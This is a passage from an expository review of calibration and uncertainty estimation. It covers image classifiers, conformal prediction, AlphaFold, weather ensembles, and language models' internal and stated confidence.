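Applying the same correction to every answer can't show which confident answers are wrong. Suppose a network gives three labels scores of 4, 1 and 0 for each of 200 photographs, and is right about 148 of them, or 74%. A temperature of 2 makes its confidence in every answer 74%, which is correct on average. But if half of the photographs are sharp, with 90 right answers, and half are blurred, with 58, that confidence is too low for the sharp photographs and too high for the blurred ones. The 52 wrong answers have the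 same confidence as the right ones, so the AUROC is 0.5 before and after the correction. When there are two labels, temperature scaling never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence. With more labels it can reorder some answers, but it adds no information about which are wrong.

The correction also depends on what counts as a right answer. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that temperature scaling and similar methods assume one correct label per example. If seven doctors in ten call a certain kind of mole benign, a dataset of majority votes records every such mole as benign. A network that gives "benign" a probability of 100% for these moles is then perfectly calibrated against the dataset, although three doctors in ten disagree. The paper instead fits the correction to the spread of the labellers' opinions, which requires only the network's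 stored scores and no retraining.

Other researchers adjust the weights after training. In *Slumbering to Precision*, Delanois, Ahuja and colleagues (2026) add a phase modelled on sleep, in which the network replays its own internal activity without labels. This method was competitive with temperature scaling, and combining the two gave the best results on AlexNet and VGG19, image networks from 2012 and 2014.

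### Newer image networks

The 2017 results suggested that networks would become worse calibrated as they became more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image classifiers and found no such general trend. Several recent designs were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. The Vision Transformer, which applies the architecture of language models to patches of an image, and MLP-Mixer were among the best. Neither relies on convolution, the older technique of applying the same small filters across an image.

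The amount of training data didn't explain the difference. After temperature scaling, one ResNet design had an ECE of 0.0185 when pretrained on 1.3 million images, 0.0182 on 12.8 million and 0.0185 on 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspected that the architecture mattered more. They also found that changing the number of bins could reverse the apparent relationship between ECE and accuracy, which is why small differences in ECE between networks deserve little weight.

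They also compared how much accuracy and calibration matter in practice. One network had an error rate 8 percentage points lower than another, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. When a system could decline to answer for a fixed penalty, the more accurate network had a lower total penalty at every rate of declining up to 70%.

Unlike the overconfident networks of 2017, some later ones are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their confidence implies. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found this in all three recent designs they tested on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021. The study did not isolate the cause, but the possible causes it lists include the architecture, the size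 and variety of the pretraining data, and training techniques such as altering the images or penalizing extreme weights.

So we can no longer assume that an accurate image network is overconfident. Results on web photographs also don't carry over reliably to other kinds of images. On four kinds of medical images, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. Temperature scaling improved calibration on the skin images about as much as it had on ImageNet, but less on the other three kinds.

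### When the inputs change

A temperature fitted to one set of images may be wrong for another. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this with images, text and records of clicks on advertisements. They distorted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of intensity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, for every method of estimating uncertainty they tried.

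Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images and mild distortions, but its ECE rose considerably as the distortion grew. On shifted advertising data, its Brier score was worse than with no correction. Ensembles, which average the forecasts of several networks, performed best under shift on most tasks, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Ovadia and colleagues still saw considerable room for improvement.

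The networks that Hekler and colleagues tested behaved differently. On a new set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, the ECE of older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while the ECE of recent ones fell by 0.022 to 0.037. This improvement is partly accidental, because the gap between confidence and accuracy can shrink when accuracy falls faster than confidence. For example, if a network classifies 86% of clear photographs correctly with an average confidence of 77%, and blur reduces both figures to 70%, the gap disappears, but the network may be no better at recognizing which photographs are hard.

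The same example shows how recalibration can do harm. A temperature fitted to the clear photographs would raise confidence on them to about 86%, but it would also raise confidence on the blurred ones, where 70% was already correct. Hekler and colleagues observed this with EVA, a recent network. Temperature scaling increased its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels of distortion.

When they distorted the skin images, calibration worsened along with accuracy in every network, as it had in 2019. They concluded that the robustness on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar pictures, not from the architecture. That is plausible, but they compared ready-made networks that differed in several ways at once. Minderer and colleagues had also found no consistent effect of pretraining on calibration for familiar images.

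### Far from the training data

For one common type of network, mathematics gives a reason to expect high confidence on very strange inputs. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, start from the fact that such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, every score is a linear function of the input:

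f(x) = Vx + a

where V and a are fixed for that region. Now multiply an input by a larger and larger number α, so that it moves away from the origin in a straight line. After a certain point the line never leaves its last region. From there on, each score changes at a constant rate, and unless two labels have exactly the same rate, the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit. If the gap between two labels is 0.3α, softmax gives the top one 57% at an α of 1, 95% at 10 and 99.8% at 20. The confidence approaches 100% for almost every direction, however little the input resembles anything in the training data.

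Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because a network with a T of 2 still reaches the same confidence at twice the distance. The theorem matters most for inputs with no upper limit, such as a weight entered in grams instead of kilograms. Pixels have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, but Hein and colleagues still constructed noise images that received high confidence. They reduced the problem by filling half of each training batch with noise and penalizing confidence on it. This also lowered confidence on real pictures from unrelated datasets, with little effect on accuracy on the original task.

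Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, found that a new network's random weights already produce confident answers, although the network has learned nothing. They first train the network on random noise paired with random labels, with new noise and labels at every step. Because the labels have no connection with the noise, the lowest average loss with ten classes comes from giving each class 10%. Training on real images then starts from near-total uncertainty.

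They tested networks of two to six layers on between 500 and 32,000 small photographs. The noise stage reduced the calibration error at every combination of depth and dataset size, most of all for deep networks with little data. In their main comparison, the difference between average confidence and accuracy was no longer statistically detectable. They also showed the networks pictures of house numbers, which belonged to none of the ten classes. The noise-trained networks were less confident about these pictures and separated them better from familiar ones.

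The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026 as *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*. *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”* (2026), a press release from KAIST, the researchers' university in South Korea, suggests that starting from random weights may be a fundamental cause of overconfidence and can lead to false statements by generative AI. The 2024 experiments don't support such a broad claim. They involved no language models, and Cheon and Paik list the small networks and simple tasks as limitations. The mechanism that Guo and colleagues described acts late in training, after a network has fitted its examples, so starting with low confidence might matter less in a network that trains for much longer. Hein and colleagues' theorem still holds for a ReLU network that has trained on noise.

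### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of correcting the probability of a single label. The developer chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, such as 90% of the time. The simplest version works with any trained classifier. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (2008), by Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, explains the general theory.

Suppose the developer has 99 labelled photographs of moles that the network did not train on. The developer records the probability the network gave to each photograph's true label, then sorts the 99 probabilities from highest to lowest. The 90th is the threshold. If it is 15%, the set for a new photograph includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. A network output of 90% benign and 10% malignant gives the set {benign}, while 60% benign and 40% malignant gives {benign, malignant}.

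The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, the probability of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In the first 90 places it is at or above the threshold, so

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 90%

This holds even if the network is badly calibrated. A poor network just needs a lower threshold and so produces larger, less useful sets.

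The 90% is an average over patients, so it may not apply to a particular one. In a thousand cases, the sets might contain the right answer for 855 of 900 common moles and only 45 of 100 rare ones. The average is still 90%, but a patient with a rare mole has a 45% chance of a correct set. *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (2021), by Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues, starts from the known result that no useful method can guarantee the chosen rate for every individual input without assumptions about the data. Developers can set a separate threshold for each group they know about, but they need enough labelled examples from each.

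The guarantee is also an average over possible choices of the 99 photographs. For any particular 99, the threshold's true coverage is typically about 3 percentage points above or below 90%. If the new photographs come from another clinic with a different camera, the counting argument fails, because a new photograph is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking.

### AlphaFold's confidence score

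Biologists use AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, to predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Each amino acid in the prediction has a confidence score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT. This is AlphaFold's estimate of the score that this part of the prediction would get in a comparison with the real structure, so a pLDDT of 90 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right.

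Each amino acid's score is based on the distances from its central carbon atom to the other central carbon atoms within 15 ångströms in the real structure (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the percentages of these distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If the percentages are 60%, 80%, 96% and 100%, the score is 84. AlphaFold learned to estimate this score during training, when the real structures were available.

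John Jumper and colleagues checked the estimates in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), using 10,795 protein chains whose structures laboratories had determined recently. The best straight line through the results was

actual score = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

Chains with an average pLDDT of 90 scored about 88.6 on average, which is very good calibration. The correlation was 0.76, so individual chains could score well above or below the average for their pLDDT.

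AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, can mislead people who read it as confidence in the whole structure. Many proteins consist of several compact parts joined by flexible links. Because pLDDT depends on distances between nearby atoms, every part can score above 90 even when the predicted arrangement of the parts is little more than a guess. AlphaFold provides a separate measure, the predicted aligned error, for the relative positions of the parts.

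AlphaFold can also give a high pLDDT to a shape that the protein takes only some of the time. The human protein 4E-BP2 is mostly unstructured on its own, but part of it folds when it binds to another protein. AlphaFold predicts the folded shape with high confidence, probably because its training data included the bound form. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024), Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with data from X-ray experiments. Many matched closely, but some with very high confidence were wrong in their overall shape or in local detail, partly because the predictions did not account for other molecules bound to the protein or for its surroundings.

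### Probabilistic weather forecasts

Weather forecasters can check their probabilities within days by comparing them with what happened. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Ilan Price and colleagues, 2024) describes GenCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on four decades of global weather records. It generates many possible versions of the next 15 days from the current weather. If 15 out of 50 versions have heavy rain in a city on Thursday, the forecast probability is 30%. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI ensemble (a set of forecasts like these) as part of its regular service since July 2025.

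One test sorts the 50 forecast temperatures for a place and finds where the actual temperature falls among them. There are 51 possible positions, including below the lowest and above the highest, and if the system is well calibrated, each should occur equally often in the long run. An overconfident system's forecasts are too similar, so the actual temperature falls outside their range too often. Another test checks that the typical spread of the 50 forecasts is about equal to the typical error of their average. Price and colleagues found that GenCast did well on both tests.

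These tests have the same weakness as ECE. In a stable climate, fifty temperatures picked at random from the same date in past years would pass them but would be useless as a forecast. The researchers therefore also used a score that improves when the versions are close to the actual weather as well as suitably spread out. On scores of this kind, GenCast beat the European Centre's conventional ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

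Most of these tests compared forecasts with a reanalysis, which combines measurements with a physical model to estimate the weather across a grid. Forecasts that are well calibrated for a grid square tens of kilometres wide may still be poorly calibrated for a single valley.

Rare, extreme events are a greater concern. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from the training data of another AI model, FourCastNet. The resulting model forecast global weather about as accurately as the version trained on everything, but it could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. A model can therefore score well on average and still fail on the storms people most need warning about. FourCastNet produces a single forecast, though, so this is only indirect evidence about the probabilities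 from a system like GenCast.

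## Do a language model's internal probabilities track what it knows?

A weather model's 30% refers to a definite event, such as heavy rain in a city on Thursday. A language model's probabilities refer to tokens, and multiplying them gives the chance that the model will write a particular sentence in reply to a question:

P(sentence) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens, and each factor is the probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. The product is the probability that the model generates that exact sentence, not the probability that the sentence is true. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a twenty-token answer 0.12, so the longer answer looks less certain only because it is longer. Different wordings of the same answer also split its probability, and a true sentence that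 doesn't answer the question gets almost no probability. Researchers have tried several ways to turn token probabilities into confidence in an answer.

### Measures of internal confidence

The simplest approach is to remove the choice of wording. If a question comes with lettered options, the answer is a single token, and the probability of "B" is the model's confidence in option B. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used this format in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, with models from the AI company Anthropic that had up to 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). This format measures only the model's confidence in each option relative to the others listed. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", which requires the model to judge each option on its own merits, both accuracy and calibration got worse.

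Kadavath and colleagues had the model write a free-text answer, then gave it a second prompt with the question and the proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability of the option "True" P(True). It is the probability of a single token, however long the answer is. P(True) stayed near 50% for typical answers and was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no examples, but it became reasonably well calibrated with twenty worked examples. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also improved P(True), though this helped less with long answers.

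Sampling agreement uses the answers themselves. The researcher asks the same question k times and counts how many of the answers A₁ to Aₖ contradict the original answer A:

confidence in A = 1 − (number of answers that contradict A) / k

If A is "1961", then "I think he was born in 1961" and "August 4, 1961" both count as agreeing with it.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and use another language model to group those that imply each other. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these groups, calculated from each group's share of the probability. The table uses two questions from their paper, with invented counts.

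| Question | Ten answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris" (4), "It's Paris" (3), "France's capital is Paris" (3) | 1.09 | 0 |
| Which protein does the cancer drug sotorasib target? | "KRAS G12C" (6), "KRAS G12D" (4) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The model looks less certain about Paris than about the drug if we count wordings, but not if we count meanings. Counting meanings, however, depends on grouping the answers sensibly. In a question about the launch date of a television service, the grouping model put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, so the entropy was high even though the answers were compatible.

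Semantic entropy measures how spread out all the sampled answers to a question are, while sampling agreement is the share of samples that match one particular answer. In the television example, twelve of twenty answers named the same station, an agreement of 0.6. If the other eight all named a second station, the semantic entropy would be 0.67. If those eight each named a different station, the entropy would be 1.50, but agreement with the first station would still be 0.6.

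The remaining method reads the network's hidden activity, the numbers it computes between input and output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on this activity. A common form computes

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activity values at one point in the network. Training chooses w and b so that the result is high when the model's answer was right and low when it was wrong. The language model's own weights stay fixed. A probe needs only one pass through the network, but it also needs labelled examples, and it may learn which kinds of question are hard in general instead of what this model knows.

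Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to give a related estimate, P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled thirty answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict, before it wrote anything, what share were right. They trained the whole model as well as the added classifier, so P(IK) partly reflects new training. On new trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.864. On a story-completion task, the version trained only on trivia scored 0.606, while a version whose training included that task scored 0.853. P(IK) rose when the researchers added a relevant document to the prompt.

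Farquhar and colleagues compared several of these measures on 30 combinations of task and model. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, ahead of P(True) at 0.698, entropy over wordings at 0.691 and a probe of hidden activity at 0.687. The probe did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. The models were from 2023 or earlier, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the ranking may not hold for larger models.

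### Calibration before and after post-training

In an early study, Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included examples. A version trained on human preferences looked badly calibrated, but setting its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different sets of questions.

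A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It took the model's probability for each answer letter as its confidence. Confidence matched accuracy closely before post-training, but much less closely afterwards. GPT-4's probabilities were still useful, though. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), medical exam answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers with a similar probability from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were right only 55% of the time.

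*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the comparison on MMLU with six models whose weights are public, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. On average, post-training raised accuracy from 68% to 73%, but raised the ECE from 0.06 to 0.22 when the models ran in their usual chat format. (This ECE covers all four options of each question, not just the chosen one.) The ECE of the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, rose only from 0.06 to 0.11, while that of a Gemma model with 4 billion rose from 0.06 to 0.42. In all three families, the larger model was better calibrated than the smaller one after post-training.

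Most of the increase remained when the researchers removed the chat format, so the main cause is the training itself, which a later section examines. A model's internal confidence therefore depends on post-training as well as on what the model learned from text. Post-training can make a model's answers more accurate while making the probabilities it assigns to them less accurate.

### Calibration over meanings

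Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of wording, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no lettered options. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether models are also calibrated over the meanings of free-text answers. They sampled fifty answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They treated the largest group as the model's prediction and its share of the fifty as the model's confidence. If 35 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

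Pretraining never rewards this directly, since its loss applies to one token at a time. The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues propose starts from what a miscalibrated model could gain. Suppose that on a set of questions with two possible answers, a model gives its favourite 70%, but the favourite is right only 60% of the time. Ignoring differences in wording, its average loss is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

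If the model lowered the probability of every wording of its most probable answer until the total was 60%, the loss would fall to 0.673. Training to minimize the loss should lead to such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

The model writes one token at a time, though, so it has to make the adjustment from the first token onwards. That requires some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up at "Paris" before it has chosen the phrasing. Making this estimate doesn't require knowing which answer is right, because it concerns only the model's own answer. Nakkiran and colleagues have only partial proofs that training finds these adjustments when they are easy to learn, but their theory makes testable predictions. Calibration should appear in pretrained models that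 answer directly. It could break down after reinforcement learning, which doesn't minimize the same loss. It could also break down when the model reasons step by step, because the model can't predict its final answer at the start.

The researchers ran more than 650 tests on models of up to about 70 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were not, typically because they were overconfident. In one family, a version trained further on example responses stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on preferences between responses did not. To test the mechanism, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict, from the question alone, how a model's answers would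 be distributed. The models whose answer distributions were easiest to predict were also the best calibrated.

Step-by-step reasoning often made pretrained models underconfident on mathematics. For example, thirty of fifty chains of reasoning might reach the right answer while the others scatter among different mistakes. The most common answer is then right, and its confidence is 60%, the share of chains that reached it. If this happens on nearly every problem, the most common answer is right almost 100% of the time, so 60% is too low. But a user who asks only once gets the answer from a single chain, which has a 60% chance of being right, so 60% is the correct confidence for that reply. A claim about calibration therefore has to specify whether it covers the most common answer or a single reply.

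These results support the idea that pretrained models contain usable information about how likely their answers are to be right. They are less reassuring about products, because people mostly use post-trained models, often ones that reason before answering, and the theory gives no reason to expect calibration under those conditions.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Yona and colleagues consider poor discrimination the main obstacle to eliminating factual errors, and conjecture that models may never have enough information to completely separate their errors from their correct answers. They put published AUROC values at 0.70 to 0.85, drawing on an average of 0.79 from Farquhar and colleagues, a best result of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

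With an AUROC of 0.71, their simulated model had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5%. The simulation contains 25,000 invented answers. Confidence in the right answers follows a Beta(1.8, 1) curve, which leans towards high values, and confidence in the wrong ones follows a Beta(1, 1.3) curve, which leans towards low values. A correction then makes the confidence almost perfectly calibrated but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A direct calculation from the two curves gives a loss of 54% of the right answers, close to the simulated 52%.

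The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 100 questions, the model answers 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly and declines 59, so about 12% of the answers a user receives are wrong. With the same curves, reducing errors to 5% of the answers given would require the model to withhold far more of its right answers, about 97% of them.

The share of right answers a model must withhold to avoid errors depends on the shape of the curves, which AUROC doesn't capture. Suppose instead that 42% of the right answers have a confidence of 100%, with no errors among them, and that every other answer shares one lower level. The AUROC is again 0.71, but the model could now avoid every error by withholding 58% of its right answers. The simulation therefore shows that a well-calibrated model may still have to withhold many right answers to avoid errors. It doesn't show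 how many a particular model would have to withhold, which someone has to measure.

Discrimination between right and wrong answers may still improve. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that use only a model's outputs, testing them on four models and four sets of questions. No method was best in every condition, but methods that combined several signals did well in most, which suggests that single measures miss some of the available information.

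A stronger objection is that models encode the truth internally and researchers need better probes to find it. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *HACK*. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times and counted an answer as known if the model was right every time. They then changed the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to be truthful. The models now gave wrong answers to 3% to 14% of the questions whose answers they had known. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" with the new prompt.

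Next, they tried to recover the right answers by steering, which means changing the hidden activity while the model runs:

new activity = old activity + α (F − H)

F is the average activity during right answers, H is the average during wrong ones, and α sets the strength of the change. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions whose answers the model knew, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions it had failed all six times. Since steering adds no facts about the question, some of the right answers must still have been in the network. Probes trained to spot these errors with one kind of prompt worked almost as well with others.

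Yona and colleagues accept that better probes are worth looking for, but doubt that a model represents truth in the same way across rare facts. The evidence on transfer supports their doubt. P(IK)'s score fell from 0.864 to 0.606 on an unfamiliar task, and the probe tested by Farquhar and colleagues also got worse on unfamiliar datasets. *HACK* shows transfer between prompts, which is easier than transfer between subjects. Better probes will probably improve discrimination where developers have plenty of labelled questions, but it is much less clear that they will help with a rare fact for which the network stored nothing useful.

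### Errors made with high confidence

Reporting a model's internal confidence would be enough to warn users if its wrong answers always had low confidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using questions that a model could answer correctly and consistently. They induced errors with two kinds of prompt. One began with a child asking for help with a school project. The other described two students taking a test and contained deliberate spelling mistakes.

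They measured confidence in the wrong answers by the probability of the first token, by the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still fell on the confident side of the threshold. With the pretrained Mistral model and the child's prompt, about a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while in the post-trained version about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9.

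Chance doesn't seem to explain these errors. On one set of trivia questions, with confidence measured by the first token's probability, 27% of Llama's confident errors appeared with both kinds of prompt, compared with 4% when errors were selected at random. Confident errors may still be a small share of all answers. For example, if a model gets 5% of its known questions wrong and is confident in a fifth of those errors, 1% of its answers to known questions are confident errors.

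A model that faithfully reported its internal confidence would state these errors with certainty. It would do the same with a common misconception that it had learned and repeated every time, a case that Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude from what semantic entropy can detect. When the model correctly answers a plainer version of the question, asking in several ways could reveal conflicting answers, even though repeating the same prompt would not. If the model repeats a misconception however the question is worded, detecting the error requires an outside source.

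### Are these measures degrees of belief?

Philosophers call a degree of belief in a claim a credence. For example, someone who is fairly confident that it will rain tomorrow might have a credence of 0.8 in rain. Researchers who measure a language model's "confidence" often write as if they were measuring its credences. In *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models* (2024), Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that researchers mean this literally, and that it is plausible, though not established, that language models have credences. But they argue that even if models have credences, the usual experiments may fail to measure them, so most published claims about models' credences could be false.

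The measurements in this section partly support that doubt. Sampling agreement rises when the user lowers the temperature, and nothing about the model determines which temperature is correct for reading its beliefs. P(True) depends on who appears to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed identical answers in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, P(True) was 16 percentage points higher on average in the model's turn. A credence in a factual claim shouldn't change for that reason alone. Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same written reasoning.

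Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set out what a better measurement would need in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They propose four conditions for an internal pattern to count as something like a belief:

- Accuracy: the pattern should generally fit the facts in cases where the model could be expected to get them right.
- Coherence: the values should fit together logically. A probe that gives 0.8 to "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and 0.7 to its denial fails this condition, because the two should add up to 1.
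- Uniformity: the same pattern should work across different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on the pattern when it produces its output.

Existing measures only partly meet these conditions. Many are fairly accurate. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that two earlier kinds of probe failed to generalize in very basic ways, such as from statements to their negations, which is evidence against coherence. P(IK) transfers weakly, which is evidence against uniformity. The steering experiment is evidence of use, because changing the hidden activity changed the answers.

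Some sceptics go further and argue that language models can't have beliefs at all, because training only teaches them to predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this doesn't follow. Evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, and accurate beliefs helped some of them survive. Similarly, keeping track of what is true might help a network predict text about the world. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given network does this. Some incoherence in a model's probabilities doesn't settle whether it has beliefs, because people's judgements of probability also shift with the wording of a question.

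A measure of uncertainty can be useful even if it is not a credence, or degree of belief. Semantic entropy can flag an arbitrary answer whether or not the model believes anything, just as a weather model's probabilities are useful although nobody thinks the model has beliefs. Whether a language model has beliefs matters more when someone calls its reports honest or dishonest, because that presupposes it has an opinion to express.

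## When a language model states a percentage, how often is it right?

Most people who use a chatbot can't see its token probabilities or hidden activity, but they can ask it how sure it is. The model writes the percentage one token at a time, like any other text, so a stated confidence of 90% isn't a direct reading of a probability inside the network. Researchers have to test whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

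How closely a stated percentage matches the model's accuracy depends heavily on the questions. Many models state 80% to 100% confidence in almost every answer, which may be about right for easy questions but is far too high for hard ones. Models' forecasts of real events can be much better calibrated.

### Asking for a number

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, used a typical request: "After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100." By the time the model writes the number, the text before it includes the model's own answer and any reasoning. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, write the probability of each possible rating as

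π(c | x, r, a)

where c is the stated confidence, x the question, r the reasoning and a the answer. If the request asks for a rating before the answer, r and a are missing, and the number can reflect only how hard the question looks. The wording of the request is also part of the text before the number, so a new wording can change the rating of the same answer.

The percentage a model states also depends on the temperature setting. Suppose that after an answer, a model gives "95" a probability of 60%, "90" a probability of 30% and "50" a probability of 10%. At a temperature of zero it always writes 95, which doesn't reflect the 10% probability of a much lower rating. Over many draws at a temperature of 1, the average rating would be 89.

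*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares different wordings and scales, such as 0.0 to 1.0 and 0 to 10, for the same questions. Larger models gave more consistent ratings across these versions. Wang and Zhang describe two methods that change the task itself. One asks for several candidate answers with a probability for each. The other adds "none of the above" and requires the probabilities to sum to 1. For the television question, a model might give 45% to one station, 30% to another and 25% to neither. If it gives one station 90%, only 10% is left for everything else, which may restrain overconfidence.

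Researchers score stated confidence with the same measures as internal confidence. The Brier score shows what a bad number costs. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states c, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, stating 40% gives 0.24, stating 50% gives 0.25 and stating 95% gives 0.54.

### The early experiments

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to rate how likely its answers to arithmetic questions were to be right. The target rating for each question was the share of questions of that type that GPT-3 got right. The trained model was well calibrated on similar questions and moderately calibrated on other kinds of arithmetic.

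In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues tested whether chatbots could give useful confidence ratings without such training. The numbers that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated were usually better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, often with about half the calibration error. This is partly because post-training can badly distort a model's token probabilities. With simple prompts, the stated numbers were still too high.

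In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Miao Xiong and colleagues tested five models on eight sets of questions. Most of the models' confidence ratings were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. They suggest that the models may be imitating the way people talk about confidence. The ratings were also poor at predicting which answers were wrong.

Stated percentages that are better calibrated than token probabilities aren't necessarily better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares the two on 2,487 questions in the style of US medical exams. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, consistently stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also high, but exceeded 80% significantly more often for right answers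 than for wrong ones.

### Ratings near the top of the scale

Cacioli gave 524 trivia questions to seven post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, 91.7% of a model's confidence ratings were 95 or higher, although most of the models got only 59% to 76% of the questions right. Two models never gave a rating below 50.

Cacioli considers this a more basic failure than miscalibration, because no correction can separate right answers from wrong ones when both have the same rating. The AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and for most of the models it depended on the small share of ratings below the maximum.

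A different scale didn't help. When Cacioli replaced the percentages with ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", few ratings stayed at the top, but the accuracy of five models fell below 5%. The instructions mentioned "the answer above" before the model had given one, so this particular prompt may have caused the drop. The experiment also used a temperature of zero, which hides less likely ratings. Still, the models' average rating fell as questions got harder, so the ratings contained some information.

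A follow-up, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model answered 57% correctly, yet 97.7% of its confidence ratings were at the top of the scale. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 means they separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance and 1 means they separate them perfectly. A measure based on the probabilities of the answer's first token scored 0.70.

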